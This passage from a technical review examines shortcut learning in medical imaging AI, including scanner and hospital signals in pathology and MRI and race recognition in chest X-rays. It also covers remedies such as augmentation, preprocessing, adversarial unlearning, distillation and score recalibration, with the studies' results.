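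For a second task, predicting whether colorectal cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, the AUC rose significantly with all eight models. With Virchow2, the AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.73, and agreement between slides rose from 83% to 97%. Stronger penalties kept improving agreement, but beyond a certain point accuracy fell, so developers have to choose the strength separately for each model and task.

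A linear classifier using the frozen features could still identify which of the five scanners had made an image, with 98.6% to 100% accuracy on patients from the separate trial. The scanner signal was therefore still almost fully available to the prediction network, but the network had learned to rely on it much less. A developer who checked only this classifier's accuracy would have missed the improvement.

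### How far matched tissue goes

These experiments are the strongest evidence so far that models can learn things from real acquisition differences that they do not learn from generic colour changes. SPECTRA improved models on scanners, stains and hospitals that were absent from its training data, and Henriksen and colleagues improved consistency and accuracy in patients from another trial. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a smaller study of seven models on soft tissue tumours, found that adding a few slides with varied staining to the training data also made the better foundation models more robust.

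The SPECTRA experiments did not include a direct comparison with a version trained in the same way on artificial colour changes. Such changes may achieve part of the gain. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) trained small added layers with strong augmentation and found fewer signs of dataset-specific information in the features.

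Some models also keep a strong site signal after tuning. Filiot and colleagues raised Phikon's index on lymph node tiles from 0.01 to only 0.24, so neighbours that shared only the centre still outnumbered those that shared only the diagnosis by about three to one.

A model can learn from matched slides to ignore only the differences those slides contain. All the PLISM slides came from one set of tissue samples at one institution, so each sample had the same fixation and embedding regardless of how it was later stained or scanned. Tuning on these slides therefore does not train a model to ignore differences in those earlier steps. Rescanning a patient's tissue also cannot correct for one hospital treating sicker patients than another.

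## Patient race in chest X-rays under cropping, contrast changes and strong distortion

Some shortcut cues, such as race, come from the patient rather than the laboratory or the scanner. According to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*, neural networks can recognise a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray, although radiologists do no better than guessing.

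Race is a harder test of preprocessing than a metal marker, which a developer can crop out after noticing it. Nobody has found the part of an X-ray that shows race, so developers can only alter the image broadly and measure how much a model's ability to recognize race falls.

Disease models may serve some groups worse than others. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* defines underdiagnosis as falsely calling a patient healthy, which can leave that patient untreated. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) recounts that paper's main result, that models made this mistake more often for patients who were female, younger, Black, Hispanic or on Medicaid. If a disease is more common in one group's training labels, a model that recognises the group could use group membership as a shortcut.

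### Filtering, shrinking and cropping

The first large set of experiments appeared in a preprint, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), and then in a journal article, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022). The team trained networks to tell Asian, Black and White patients apart in three American collections of chest X-rays. They treated race as a social category that patients report, not as genetic ancestry. The AUC was 0.97 to 0.99 on new images from the collection used for training and 0.91 to 0.98 on images from the other two. Light augmentation (flips, rotations of up to 15 degrees and zooms of up to 10%) did not prevent the networks from identifying race.

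The obvious explanations accounted for little of the models' ability to predict race. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together gave 0.65. Bone density differs on average between Black and White patients, but when the researchers clipped the brightest pixels, which show bone, the AUC for Black patients was still about 0.95. But a network trained on data with the same mix of diseases in every group had an AUC of only 0.75, although balancing the data may also have left fewer training images.

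The researchers then degraded the X-rays from the MIMIC collection in many ways. They trained some networks on the degraded images and others on ordinary X-rays, with the degraded ones used only for testing.

| What the network received in the test | Trained on the same kind of image? | AUC for race |
|---|---|---|
| Full image | yes | 0.93–0.94 |
| One narrow band of detail, from coarse to fine | yes | 0.75–0.87 |
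| One ninth of the image | yes | 0.60–0.88 |
| Image shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels | yes | 0.78–0.79 |
| Image shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels | yes | 0.63–0.66 |
| Everything except the lungs | no | 0.85–0.87 |
| Lungs only | no | 0.68–0.74 |
| Image with added noise | no | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred image | no | 0.64–0.72 |

The figures for bands and ninths are for distinguishing White patients from all others. To make the bands, the researchers described each image as a sum of waves, from broad ones that carry the outline of the chest to fine ones that carry texture, and kept only a narrow range. Every range they tried contained information about race, so an augmentation that only blurs images leaves much of the signal in place. When only the finest detail remained, the radiologists on the team could not tell that the image was an X-ray, but a network could still recognise race.

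The signal for race is also spread across the image. Removing any one ninth of the image left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91. A single ninth on its own gave an AUC of 0.87 or 0.88 if it came from the top row and 0.60 to 0.75 if it came from the bottom. Cropping to the lungs would therefore keep many of the areas that reveal race.

The last four rows of the table probably overstate how much race information the changes removed, because those networks had never seen such images in training. Similarly, a site classifier failed on blurred slices of the harmonised brain scans because they were unfamiliar. The noise and blur figures are also uncertain because a supplementary table in the preprint has lower values than the text, at 0.64 to 0.72 for noise and 0.59 to 0.64 for blur.

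Shrinking the images impaired race prediction more than hospital identification. The AUC for race was above 0.95 at 160 pixels, 0.90 to 0.92 at 80 pixels and below 0.80 at 32 pixels. At 32 pixels, Dack and Dai's network still identified the source collection with an F1 score of 93.7. The two measures are not directly comparable, but race prediction seems to depend more on fine detail.

Normalisation can remove one part of the signal. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, gave their models only the number of pixels at each brightness, and the models could still identify race. Histogram equalisation gives every image nearly the same counts, so it should remove that cue, but it leaves the cues in shape and texture.

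Staff technique and equipment also contribute to race recognition. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) links it to how staff take the X-ray, including the direction of the beam. These differences are unlikely to fully explain it, because Gichoya and colleagues' networks still recognised race when trained on images from one type of equipment or one hospital location.

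None of this shows that a disease model uses race. Banerjee and colleagues came closer in the preprint, where they probed a disease network and recovered race with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.86. They inferred that disease models are likely to bring racial cues into their decisions, but a successful probe does not show that the diagnosis depends on race. Using race may also do little to improve a model's accuracy on most diagnoses, because 14 diagnostic labels together predict race with an AUC of only 0.61. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish any new difference in performance between racial groups.

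### Rotating, shearing and warping the chest

The best evidence that augmentation can help comes from Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*. They used 194,359 chest X-rays from MIMIC and distorted them far more than developers usually do. They rotated images by up to 90 degrees in either direction, sheared them by up to 45 degrees, shrank them to as little as 40% of their size and applied a fisheye effect around a random point.

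Before the comparison, the researchers normalised every X-ray by equalising its histogram. On these images, a network trained without augmentation recognised race with AUCs of 0.937 for Asian patients, 0.954 for Black patients and 0.950 for White patients. Equalisation should have removed most of the brightness cue that Burns and colleagues found, so the networks must have had plenty of other information about race.

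With distorted images in both training and testing, the AUCs fell to 0.712, 0.826 and 0.821. Recognition of age also became much worse, with the AUC for patients between 60 and 80, for example, falling from 0.795 to 0.581. Diagnostic accuracy fell only slightly. The average AUC for ten findings, such as pneumonia and an enlarged heart, went from 0.744 to 0.724. This is a much better result than blurring an image until neither race nor disease is visible. The distortion method also requires no information about patients' race, and developers can apply it to any network.

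The AUC for sex, by contrast, barely fell, from 0.992 to 0.986, probably because breast tissue casts a large shadow that remains visible when the image is rotated or stretched. In a smaller experiment on brain MRI, milder distortions reduced the AUC for sex from 0.856 to 0.555, close to chance. Random scaling hides brain size, a real indicator of sex that affine alignment also removed. An augmentation can therefore hide a patient characteristic in one kind of image but not in another.

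Race recognition probably fell because race was harder to learn when the chest could appear at any angle and in many shapes, rather than because the distortions destroyed most of the information. Rotating an image moves its pixels but loses little detail. Shrinking does lose detail, but even the smallest images, at 40% of 224 pixels, were about 90 pixels wide, and Gichoya and colleagues' networks reached 0.90 to 0.92 with images only 80 pixels wide. Longer training or a larger network might recover some of the loss.

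In the clinic, a model receives ordinary X-rays, which still contain all their race information, so the more relevant test is what a disease model retains after training on distorted images. Wang and colleagues probed their disease networks for race, age and sex. The probes were less accurate when the network had trained on distorted images, so augmentation did change what the network learned. But race information remained, and in the direct comparison on distorted images, race was still easier to recognise than the radiological findings.

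Strong distortion can also damage signs of disease. Doctors judge whether a heart is enlarged by comparing its width with the width of the chest. A fisheye effect centred on the heart magnifies it more than the ribs, so a normal heart may look enlarged but still be labelled normal. The average AUC fell only slightly, but the AUC for a particular finding could have fallen more.

### Smaller gaps between groups?

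Wang and colleagues tried to hide patients' race to make disease models fairer. They report that augmented training reduced the gap in error rates between racial groups by 5.45%, between age groups by 13.94% and between the sexes by 22.22%. The underlying numbers, shown in the table with 95% intervals in brackets, are less impressive.

| Gap between groups | Ordinary training | Augmented training |
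|---|---|---|
| Race, error rate | 0.055 (0.010 to 0.100) | 0.052 (0.007 to 0.097) |
| Race, AUC | 0.040 (−0.020 to 0.099) | 0.035 (−0.016 to 0.086) |
| Age, error rate | 0.208 (−0.060 to 0.476) | 0.179 (−0.040 to 0.397) |
| Age, AUC | 0.114 (0.012 to 0.215) | 0.125 (0.041 to 0.209) |
| Sex, error rate | 0.027 (−0.009 to 0.063) | 0.021 (−0.014 to 0.055) |
| Sex, AUC | 0.010 (−0.009 to 0.030) | 0.014 (−0.014 to 0.042) |

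For race, the gap in error rates shrank by 0.003, or three errors per 1,000 images. Each interval is about 30 times as wide as that reduction. Both versions of the model were tested on the same patients, so a paired comparison might be more precise than these overlapping intervals suggest, but these results don't show a clear improvement. Across five performance measures for each of the three characteristics, 10 of the 15 gaps shrank with augmented training and five grew, including the age gap in AUC.

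The gaps also did not change in line with the networks' ability to recognise patients' characteristics. Distortion hardly affected recognition of sex, yet the sex gap in error rates shrank by the largest percentage. It made age much harder to recognise, yet the age gap in AUC grew. If the models' use of these characteristics had caused the gaps, one would expect changes in the gaps to match changes in recognition more closely.

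Distorting the X-rays only at test time worked about as well for race. The researchers gave an ordinarily trained model twelve distorted copies of each X-ray and averaged the scores. The race gap in error rates was then 0.047 (interval −0.002 to 0.096). A hospital that cannot retrain a model could use this method, but the interval is again too wide to establish a benefit.

The gaps narrowed more in the brain MRI experiment, where the model detected Alzheimer's disease. The difference in error rates between people under and over 75 fell from 0.273 to 0.128, and the difference between the sexes fell from 0.258 to 0.178. However, the test set had only 243 scans, and neither age nor sex was statistically significantly associated with the disease in these data. Using either as a shortcut would have done little to make the model more accurate, so something else may have narrowed the gaps.

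### Cropping, masking and CLAHE

Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, compared three routine preprocessing steps for chest X-rays. Cropping kept a rectangle around the lungs. Masking removed everything except the lungs and a margin around them. CLAHE, a local form of histogram equalisation, evened out the contrast in small tiles.

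They trained a DenseNet-121 to detect disease in about 34,000 MIMIC images, one per patient, with light augmentation in every version. They then froze the network and trained a probe to predict which of four racial and ethnic groups each patient belonged to. The external test used 51,627 CheXpert images. The table shows averages over five training runs, and its last column gives the average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups.

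| Preprocessing | Race AUC, MIMIC | Race AUC, CheXpert | Diagnostic AUC, MIMIC | Diagnostic AUC, CheXpert | Racial gap, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Lung cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Lung masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| CLAHE | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 | 0.071 |

Race was much harder to recover here than in the preprint's probe, even without any of the three steps. The networks, training data and racial groups all differed. Sutariya and Petersen also built a MIMIC test set in which every group had the same number of positive cases of each disease, so recognising disease would help a probe little. They describe their baseline as strong because they used only frontal views, chose the image with the most disease labels for each patient and augmented the training images. They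 note that preprocessing might have a different effect in a more basic setting.

On CheXpert, cropping had a better trade-off than masking. It lowered the race AUC by 0.030 and the diagnostic AUC by only 0.004. Masking lowered the race AUC by 0.057 but also lowered the diagnostic AUC by 0.046, which is enough to matter to a hospital. The sharp edges that a mask creates may partly explain this loss, and masking also removes context that can help with diagnosis. The software that outlines the lungs might also work less consistently on another hospital's images.

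Sutariya and Petersen conclude that cropping reduces the racial information in the network. The MIMIC results don't support this well, because all four race AUCs were between 0.630 and 0.642. The probe was trained on MIMIC images, so its lower score on CheXpert may mean only that it transferred less well to another hospital. This is especially plausible for masking, where diagnosis also transferred badly. Training a new probe on CheXpert images would show whether the network's features still reveal race there.

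CLAHE, which evens out local contrast, had almost no effect on race recognition. One would expect this if both shape and fine texture contain information about race, since CLAHE removes neither.

Less race information did not mean smaller gaps in diagnostic AUC between groups either. Masking gave the lowest race AUC on CheXpert but the largest gap. CLAHE left the race AUC unchanged, but the gap was slightly smaller than at baseline. Four preprocessing versions are too few to establish a pattern, but Wang and colleagues' results were consistent with this.

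When developers alter X-rays to reduce racial information, the loss of diagnostic accuracy depends on how much the alteration also disturbs signs of disease. Removing a cue completely lowers accuracy substantially when the cue and the disease are closely linked, as He and colleagues showed with chest drains. Race is more weakly linked to most chest findings, so much of the accuracy loss here probably comes from imprecise methods.

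### One cut-off for every group

If hiding race does not reliably close the gaps, they may have another source. Lotfinia and colleagues examined one possible source, the threshold score above which a model classifies an image as positive. Developers normally use the same threshold for everyone.

Suppose a model's scores in group A are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for healthy patients and 1.5 for sick patients. Group B has the same distributions, but all its scores are 0.5 higher. The model ranks sick patients above healthy ones equally well in both groups, with an AUC of 0.86. At a shared threshold of 1, however, it flags 16% of healthy patients and 69% of sick patients in group A, compared with 31% and 84% in group B, so it misses more disease in group A and raises more false alarms in group B. Raising the threshold to 1.5 for group B would make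 the rates equal without retraining.

Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether real models behave like this. They trained a linear classifier on frozen features for each pairing of nine public image networks and 13 chest findings, which gave 117 models. They set each threshold to detect 80% of positive cases in a validation set. Race was available for MIMIC and CheXpert, which each come from one hospital.

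Lotfinia and colleagues found no statistically significant racial difference in AUC within either hospital for any of the 117 models, but false positive rates did differ. In MIMIC, the difference was significant for 107 models, with a median of 12 extra false positives per 100 healthy images in the group with the highest rate, compared with about 4 expected by chance. In CheXpert, it was significant for 54 models, with a median of 6, compared with about 3 expected by chance.

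Models tended to miss disease more often in groups where they raised fewer false alarms. Among MIMIC patients under 40, the typical model flagged a finding in 13% of Hispanic patients and 28% of White patients who did not have it. It missed the finding in 50% of Hispanic patients and 30% of White patients who did.

Across the pooled test patients from all hospitals, 40 of the 117 models had a significant racial difference in AUC. This result is misleading because all the Hispanic patients came from MIMIC and most of the Asian patients came from CheXpert, so part of the apparent difference between races was a difference between hospitals.

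The AUC result does not rule out real racial differences in ranking that were too small to reach significance. In MIMIC, a typical racial difference would have had to exceed about 0.08 to be significant even before correction for multiple tests, and the median difference was 0.06. Lotfinia and colleagues note that a non-significant difference is not evidence of equal performance.

Evidence is mixed on whether encoded race is to blame. In a *Nature Medicine* study reported by Inside Precision Medicine, the models that were best at predicting demographic traits were also the least accurate for some groups. Lotfinia and colleagues, however, found that the racial gap in false positives hardly depended on the network. Averaged over the two hospitals, the median gap was 0.092 for the public networks and 0.093 for a network with random weights. Pretraining on equal numbers of images from each racial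 group did not remove the gap either, with a median of 0.096. The gap therefore does not come from something that only pretrained networks learn about race.

A racial shortcut is still possible, because it would produce just this pattern. A calibrated model's score, written as log odds, is

log odds of disease = evidence from the image + log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the share of patients with the disease. A model that recognises race can use a different p for each group, just as one that recognises the hospital can. With p at 20% in one group and 10% in another, the first group's scores rise by log(0.25) − log(0.111), or about 0.81. Everyone in the group gets the same increase, so the AUC within the group stays the same while the false positive rate at a shared threshold goes up.

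The network with random weights does not rule this out. Untrained networks preserved information about the scanning site in brain images, and one could preserve information about race in the same way. The linear classifier on top was trained on diagnoses, so it could have learned to use any racial information in the features. Balancing the pretraining images by race would not prevent this, because the final classifiers were still trained on data with the usual disease rates. Lotfinia and colleagues did not probe their networks for race in the main analysis.

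The scores may also shift for reasons unrelated to race recognition. Patients in one group may be sicker on average or have other conditions that resemble the finding. Age and the direction of the X-ray beam also matter, but the racial gap in false positives remained significant for 88 of the 117 models when the researchers compared patients of similar age, at the same hospital and with the same type of view. To isolate the shortcut, they could retrain the final classifiers on data where each disease is equally common in every racial group. If the gap disappeared, the models had probably been using race to adjust for prevalence.

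Hospitals can adjust the threshold without first establishing the cause, although Lotfinia and colleagues did not test whether separate thresholds would help. Using a separate threshold for each racial group requires a record of every patient's race. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* describes an alternative based on the type of X-ray view, which hospitals already know. Using a separate threshold for each view reduced a racial difference in underdiagnosis.

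## Methods that go beyond standard preprocessing

Developers can also counter a shortcut by changing the training data, the features a network learns, the labels it learns from or its final scores. These methods require more than standard preprocessing does, because most depend on developers knowing which cue they want to remove, and several need a record of that cue for every training image.

### Training on simulated scans

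SynthSeg, which Billot and colleagues developed to outline structures in brain scans, trains a network on artificial scans. The software starts with a map that labels each voxel of a brain as, for example, hippocampus or white matter. It bends the map at random, picks a random average and spread of brightness for each structure, and fills in the voxels to match. It then adds a random bias field, blurs the scan, and lowers its resolution by random amounts. The network is trained to reproduce the map from the finished scan.

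SynthSeg covers more site variation than random brightness changes do. Ordinary brightness augmentation applies one increasing curve to the whole image, so tissue that was brighter than its neighbour stays brighter. It therefore cannot convert between two common types of MRI, because white matter is brighter than grey matter in one and darker in the other. SynthSeg can produce both because it draws each tissue's brightness separately. It also randomises resolution, which covers differences in sharpness and slice thickness that brightness changes do not affect. Billot and colleagues tested a single network, without retraining it, on 5,000 scans of six types, including CT, at ten resolutions.

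A method that works for outlining brain structures may not work for diagnosis. Information about the hospital hardly helps a network find the hippocampus, but it helps a great deal with diagnosis if one hospital treats more sick people. Simulated scans would not remove this shortcut, because they keep the shapes in the original maps, and shape can reveal the site. Souza and colleagues' network identified the site from maps of brain shape alone 54% of the time.

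The simulation can also erase signs of disease. If nobody has labelled a faint lesion in the map, the software fills that area with the same random brightness as the healthy tissue around it. The approach therefore works better for diseases that change the size or shape of labelled structures than for diseases that change the tissue inside them.

### Unlearning the scanner

Another option is to change the features a model learns instead of the images. Dinsdale, Jenkinson and Namburete (2021), in *Deep learning-based unlearning of dataset bias for MRI harmonisation and confound removal*, trained a network to predict age from brain scans using features meant to carry no information about the scanner. They did this by training the network against a classifier that was trained to identify the scanner from those features.

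Each batch of scans goes through three steps. The software first adjusts the main network to predict age more accurately. It then freezes the features and trains the classifier to identify the scanner from them. Finally, it freezes the classifier and adjusts the features to minimise

−(1/N) Σ log pₙ

where N is the number of scanners and pₙ is the probability that the classifier assigns to scanner n. With three scanners, probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give a loss of 2.03. The lowest possible loss, 1.10, occurs when all three probabilities are equal.

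A simpler version changes the features to make the classifier wrong. When Dinsdale and colleagues tried this with two datasets, the classifier was right only 7.2% of the time. The features still revealed the scanner, because reversing the classifier's answers would identify it 92.8% of the time. Changing the features so that the classifier gives each scanner equal probability avoids this problem.

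The researchers resampled and z-scored scans from three studies, each with its own scanner. Because UK Biobank supplied most of the scans, they also trained a control network that weighted the three datasets equally, without any unlearning.

| Training | Age error, UK Biobank (years) | Age error, OASIS | Age error, Whitehall | Scanner identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.24 | 4.19 | 2.89 | 96% |
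| Equal weights | 3.55 | 3.90 | 2.62 | 98% |
| Equal weights and unlearning | 3.38 | 3.90 | 2.56 | 34% |

With unlearning, the scanner classifier did hardly better than the 33% expected from guessing, but age prediction barely changed compared with the equal-weights control. The three studies had similar age ranges, so knowing the scanner helped little in predicting age, and there was not much of a shortcut to remove.

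Unlearning helped far more when the scanner did predict age. The researchers trained networks on subsets of UK Biobank and OASIS whose ages overlapped by only ten years, then tested them on people of all ages. Ordinary training gave average errors of 9.7 and 13.6 years on the two datasets, and unlearning reduced them to 4.2 and 4.3. The researchers did not repeat the equal-weighting control here, so some of this gain may have come from the weighting. The errors fell further, to 3.9 and 4.0, when the unlearning steps used only people in the overlapping age range. Across the full range, removing information about the scanner also removes some information about age.

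For a model that detects a disease, developers could similarly run the unlearning steps only on images of healthy people, as long as every scanner had some. Not every scanner in Souza and colleagues' Parkinson's dataset did.

The evidence for a benefit on new scanners is weaker. A network trained on OASIS and Whitehall had an error of 4.56 years on UK Biobank with equal weights and 3.38 with unlearning. For the other two datasets, unlearning changed the error on unseen scans by about 0.1 years or less. The UK Biobank result is also suspiciously good and needs repeating, because its average error and spread match, to two decimal places, those of the network trained on thousands of UK Biobank scans.

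How well unlearning works also depends on where developers attach the scanner classifier. In a network that outlined brain tissue, attaching it at the narrowest layer still left the scanner identifiable from the final layer with 100% accuracy, probably because other connections carried scanner information around the narrowest layer. Attaching it at the final layer reduced the accuracy to 51%, close to chance for two scanners. Unlearning nearly doubled the training time per batch, and each new task needs its own network.

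### Separating the disease from the cue

Müller and Berens compared adversarial unlearning, the general name for training features against a classifier, with methods that give the cue its own features. In these methods, a network produces four features. Two of them, z₁, predict the disease, and the other two, z₂, predict the cue. Training minimises

prediction error + λ · D(z₁, z₂)

where D measures how strongly the two pairs depend on each other and λ sets the weight of that penalty. The researchers tried three versions of D: distance correlation, mutual information (estimated by an extra network) and maximum mean discrepancy. They also tried rebalancing, which repeats images with rare combinations of disease and cue until all combinations are equally common.

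In one task, the networks had to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the shortcut cue. In another, they had to detect drusen, deposits under the retina, in eye scans, with an artificial filter as the cue. The cue matched the diagnosis in 95% of the training images. The AUCs below come from test images in which 95% had a cue that did not match the diagnosis. The fourth column shows how often a simple classifier could recover the patient's sex from the disease features. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

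| Method | AUC, fluid around lung | AUC, drusen | Sex recovered | Training time on X-rays (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% | 6 |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% | 2 |
| Adversarial unlearning | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% | 19 |
| Adversarial unlearning, rebalanced | 0.72 | 0.92 | 61% | 8 |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% | 14 |
| Distance correlation, rebalanced | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% | 3 |
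| Mutual information | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% | 52 |
| Mutual information, rebalanced | 0.84 | 0.97 | 50% | 23 |
| Mean discrepancy | 0.49 | 0.82 | 82% | 5 |
| Mean discrepancy, rebalanced | 0.77 | 0.93 | 60% | 1 |

Combining rebalancing with distance correlation clearly helped on the eye scans, where the AUC was higher than with rebalancing alone and varied much less between training runs. On the X-rays, the difference between 0.84 and 0.85 is well within the variation between runs. The combination hid the patient's sex much better than rebalancing did, but the diagnosis was no more accurate.

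Mean discrepancy did badly on its own, probably because it compares the distributions of z₁ and z₂, so it can be zero even if one pair is an exact copy of the other. Distance correlation and mutual information are zero only when the pairs are independent.

The methods helped more as the cue became a better predictor of the label. On the eye scans, gains over ordinary training appeared once about 90% of the images with the cue also had the disease. At 98%, the best methods (mutual information, rebalancing, and rebalancing with distance correlation) raised the AUC by 0.4 to 0.5. On the X-rays, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%, but adversarial unlearning without rebalancing got worse above 90%.

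Rebalancing takes little effort and stops the cue from helping to predict the label during training, so it is a sensible first choice. But it needs at least some images of every combination of cue and label. In the early COVID-19 datasets, one source supplied all the positive images, so there were none from other sources to repeat. The benchmark also did not test hospitals or scanners as cues. These differ in many ways at once and may be harder to isolate than sex or a single filter.

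### Learning from a small clean dataset

Developers may not know what the cue is in every image, but they may be able to check a few hundred images carefully. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) trained a teacher network on a small dataset without the shortcut, then a student network on a larger dataset that contained it. The student learned from the diagnoses and, through a technique called knowledge distillation, from the teacher's scores.

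The researchers attached small classifiers to the inner layers of both networks and penalised the student when its scores at any layer differed from the teacher's. For a single score, the penalty is

s · log(s / t) + (1 − s) · log((1 − s) / (1 − t))

where s is the student's score and t is the teacher's. If the teacher gives an image 0.60, a student score of 0.65 costs only 0.005, but a confident 0.95 costs 0.33. A network that has found an easy shortcut tends to become overconfident, so this discourages it from using one. The inner layers matter because faint noise across the whole image made networks overconfident in their earliest layers. When Boland and colleagues compared only the final scores, the method worked much less well.

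They tested it on X-rays of collapsed lungs. They added one of three artificial cues to the student's training images from only one class, so that the cue predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The cues were faint noise, a small square in a fixed place, and a small square in a random place. The teacher trained on 20% of the data, without the cue. The table shows AUCs on X-rays from another hospital.

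| Training | Noise | Fixed square | Moving square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.461 | 0.548 | 0.688 |
| Random rotations and flips | 0.426 | 0.683 | 0.692 |
| CutMix (pasting patches between images) | 0.526 | 0.692 | 0.724 |
| Student with teacher | 0.733 | 0.759 | 0.763 |
| Ordinary, on images without a cue | 0.737 | 0.737 | 0.737 |

Rotations and flips helped with the fixed square because they moved it around the image, but they did not help with the noise, which looks much the same after a flip or a small rotation. The student network trained with a teacher did about as well as a network trained on images without any cue.

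This comparison favours the student, because the other methods had no clean images to learn from. It also leaves out the teacher's own accuracy. If the teacher alone had reached an AUC of about 0.73, the student's larger dataset would have added little.

The benefit of training with a teacher shrank when the noise was a weaker predictor of the class. The researchers measured the gap in sensitivity between images that followed the training pattern and images that broke it. When the noise predicted the class perfectly, the gap was 1.00 with ordinary training and 0.38 with a teacher. When the noise matched the class in only 75% of the images, the gaps were 0.45 and 0.36, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

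In a separate experiment on skin lesions, a teacher trained on only 56 photographs substantially reduced the student's reliance on a cue. A teacher could also be trained on images from another hospital, but about 400 X-rays from elsewhere worked less well than about 140 from the student's own collection. The teacher's images also have to be very clean, since the student became noticeably worse when 5% of the teacher's positive images contained the noise or the fixed square. This is a serious obstacle for site signal, because nobody can see it or crop it out. Developers would probably have to balance diagnoses across hospitals in the teacher's dataset, which these experiments did not test.

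### Recalibrating the scores

Kina and Petersen leave the shortcut in the features and correct for it in the scores. Ordinary training builds each group's disease rate into its scores, so they convert every group's scores to the same reference rate:

r′ = (π*/π) r / [ (π*/π) r + ((1 − π*)/(1 − π)) (1 − r) ]

Here r is the original score, π is the disease rate in the patient's group and π* is the reference rate.

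In the earlier example of two hospitals, patients with the same shadow scored 63% at hospital A, where 30% of patients were ill, and 17% at hospital B, where 5% were. With a reference rate of 15%, both scores become 41%, so the hospital no longer affects the score.

The researchers fit a separate correction curve for each group, using labelled images held back from training. They tested this on the network that had learned to treat chest drains as a sign of a collapsed lung. On test cases that broke the training pattern, the AUC rose from 0.23 to 0.73. On cases that followed it, the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.73, because the drain no longer helped.

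A correction curve that only rises doesn't change how patients rank within a group, so the improvement came entirely from comparisons between patients with and without a drain. The network had therefore learned real signs of a collapsed lung as well as the shortcut, and recalibration could recover those signs without retraining. Recalibration cannot help a network that has learned only the shortcut.

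The method also works with frozen foundation models, though it can overcorrect. With features from one such model, MedImageInsight, the method raised the AUC from 0.64 to 0.90 on pattern-breaking cases but lowered it from 0.90 to 0.73 on the others. Each test set had only 100 images, so small differences between methods are uncertain.

The main drawback of recalibration is that it requires each new patient's group to be identified. The hospital is already known, but a person or a program has to check each X-ray for a drain. A new hospital would also need its own labelled images before anyone could fit its curve, so recalibration is easier to use for known hospitals than for new ones.

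### Does less scanner signal mean better accuracy on a new scanner?

*Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* tests several of these remedies on 460 MRI examinations from three scanners. Fibrosis is scarring of the liver, and its most advanced stage is cirrhosis. The share of patients with cirrhosis differed by scanner, at 38%, 61% and 52%. The researchers trained each model on data from two scanners and tested it on the third, using each scanner once as the test set.

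The researchers measured performance with the C index, the chance that a model gives the sicker of two patients the higher score. They compared only patients from the same scanner, so a model could not raise its C index by recognising the scanner. When the training data included all three scanners, the main model, a neural network, performed about as well as a random forest using 198 measurements of the liver, with C indices of 0.750 and 0.723. On scanners left out of training, the neural network fell to 0.646 and the random forest to 0.561.

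Holding a scanner out also exposed a preprocessing error. The software had cropped 115 examinations in the wrong place, missing the liver, so most of their measurements were zero. Of the affected patients, 74 of the 93 on the first two scanners had cirrhosis, compared with none of the 22 on the third. A forest trained on the first two could therefore learn that zeros meant cirrhosis, and its AUC for cirrhosis on the third was 0.171. With all three scanners in the training data, the AUC was 0.726, which did not look wrong. After the researchers fixed the crop, the AUC was 0.519 with the third scanner held out and 0.568 with all three in the training data.

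They then measured how well a classifier could identify the scanner from each model's features.

| Model | AUC for identifying the scanner | C index on unseen scanners |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.935 | 0.646 |
| With random contrast, bias field, blur and noise | 0.928 | 0.609 |
| With adversarial unlearning | 0.857 | 0.640 |
| With three types of MRI as input | 0.882 | 0.562 |
| Frozen DINOv2 features | 0.998 | 0.599 |
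| Random forest | 0.995 | 0.561 |
| Random forest after ComBat | 0.999 | 0.584 |
| Logistic regression after ComBat | 0.999 | 0.643 |

Features with less scanner signal did not reliably give better results. Adversarial unlearning removed the most scanner signal, but the C index did not improve. Logistic regression after ComBat did about as well as the main network, although the scanner could be identified almost perfectly from the regression's input. Across 13 sets of features, the correlation between scanner signal and the C index was −0.37, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.21).

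This does not prove that scanner signal is harmless. Eight of the 13 entries were variants of the same liver measurements, and every set of features still identified the scanner well, so the experiment did not test what happens when the signal is nearly gone. The adversarial network in the table was also trained without the third scanner, so it could not learn to remove that scanner's signal.

A second experiment in the same paper used frozen foundation models to extract features from microscope images of lymph nodes from four hospitals. Z-scoring the features within each hospital did remove nearly all the signal that a linear classifier could use to identify the hospital. But the AUC for detecting tumours at an unseen hospital fell from 0.977 to 0.929 with Phikon and from 0.957 to 0.925 with Phikon-v2. It hardly changed with DINOv2, a model pretrained on everyday photographs.

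Differences in the amount of tumour may explain the falls. About 15% of the images from two of the hospitals showed tumour, but only 0.5% of those from another did. Giving every hospital the same average removes part of the difference between tumour and normal tissue, just as z-scoring by site erased age differences from Wachinger and colleagues' brain measurements.

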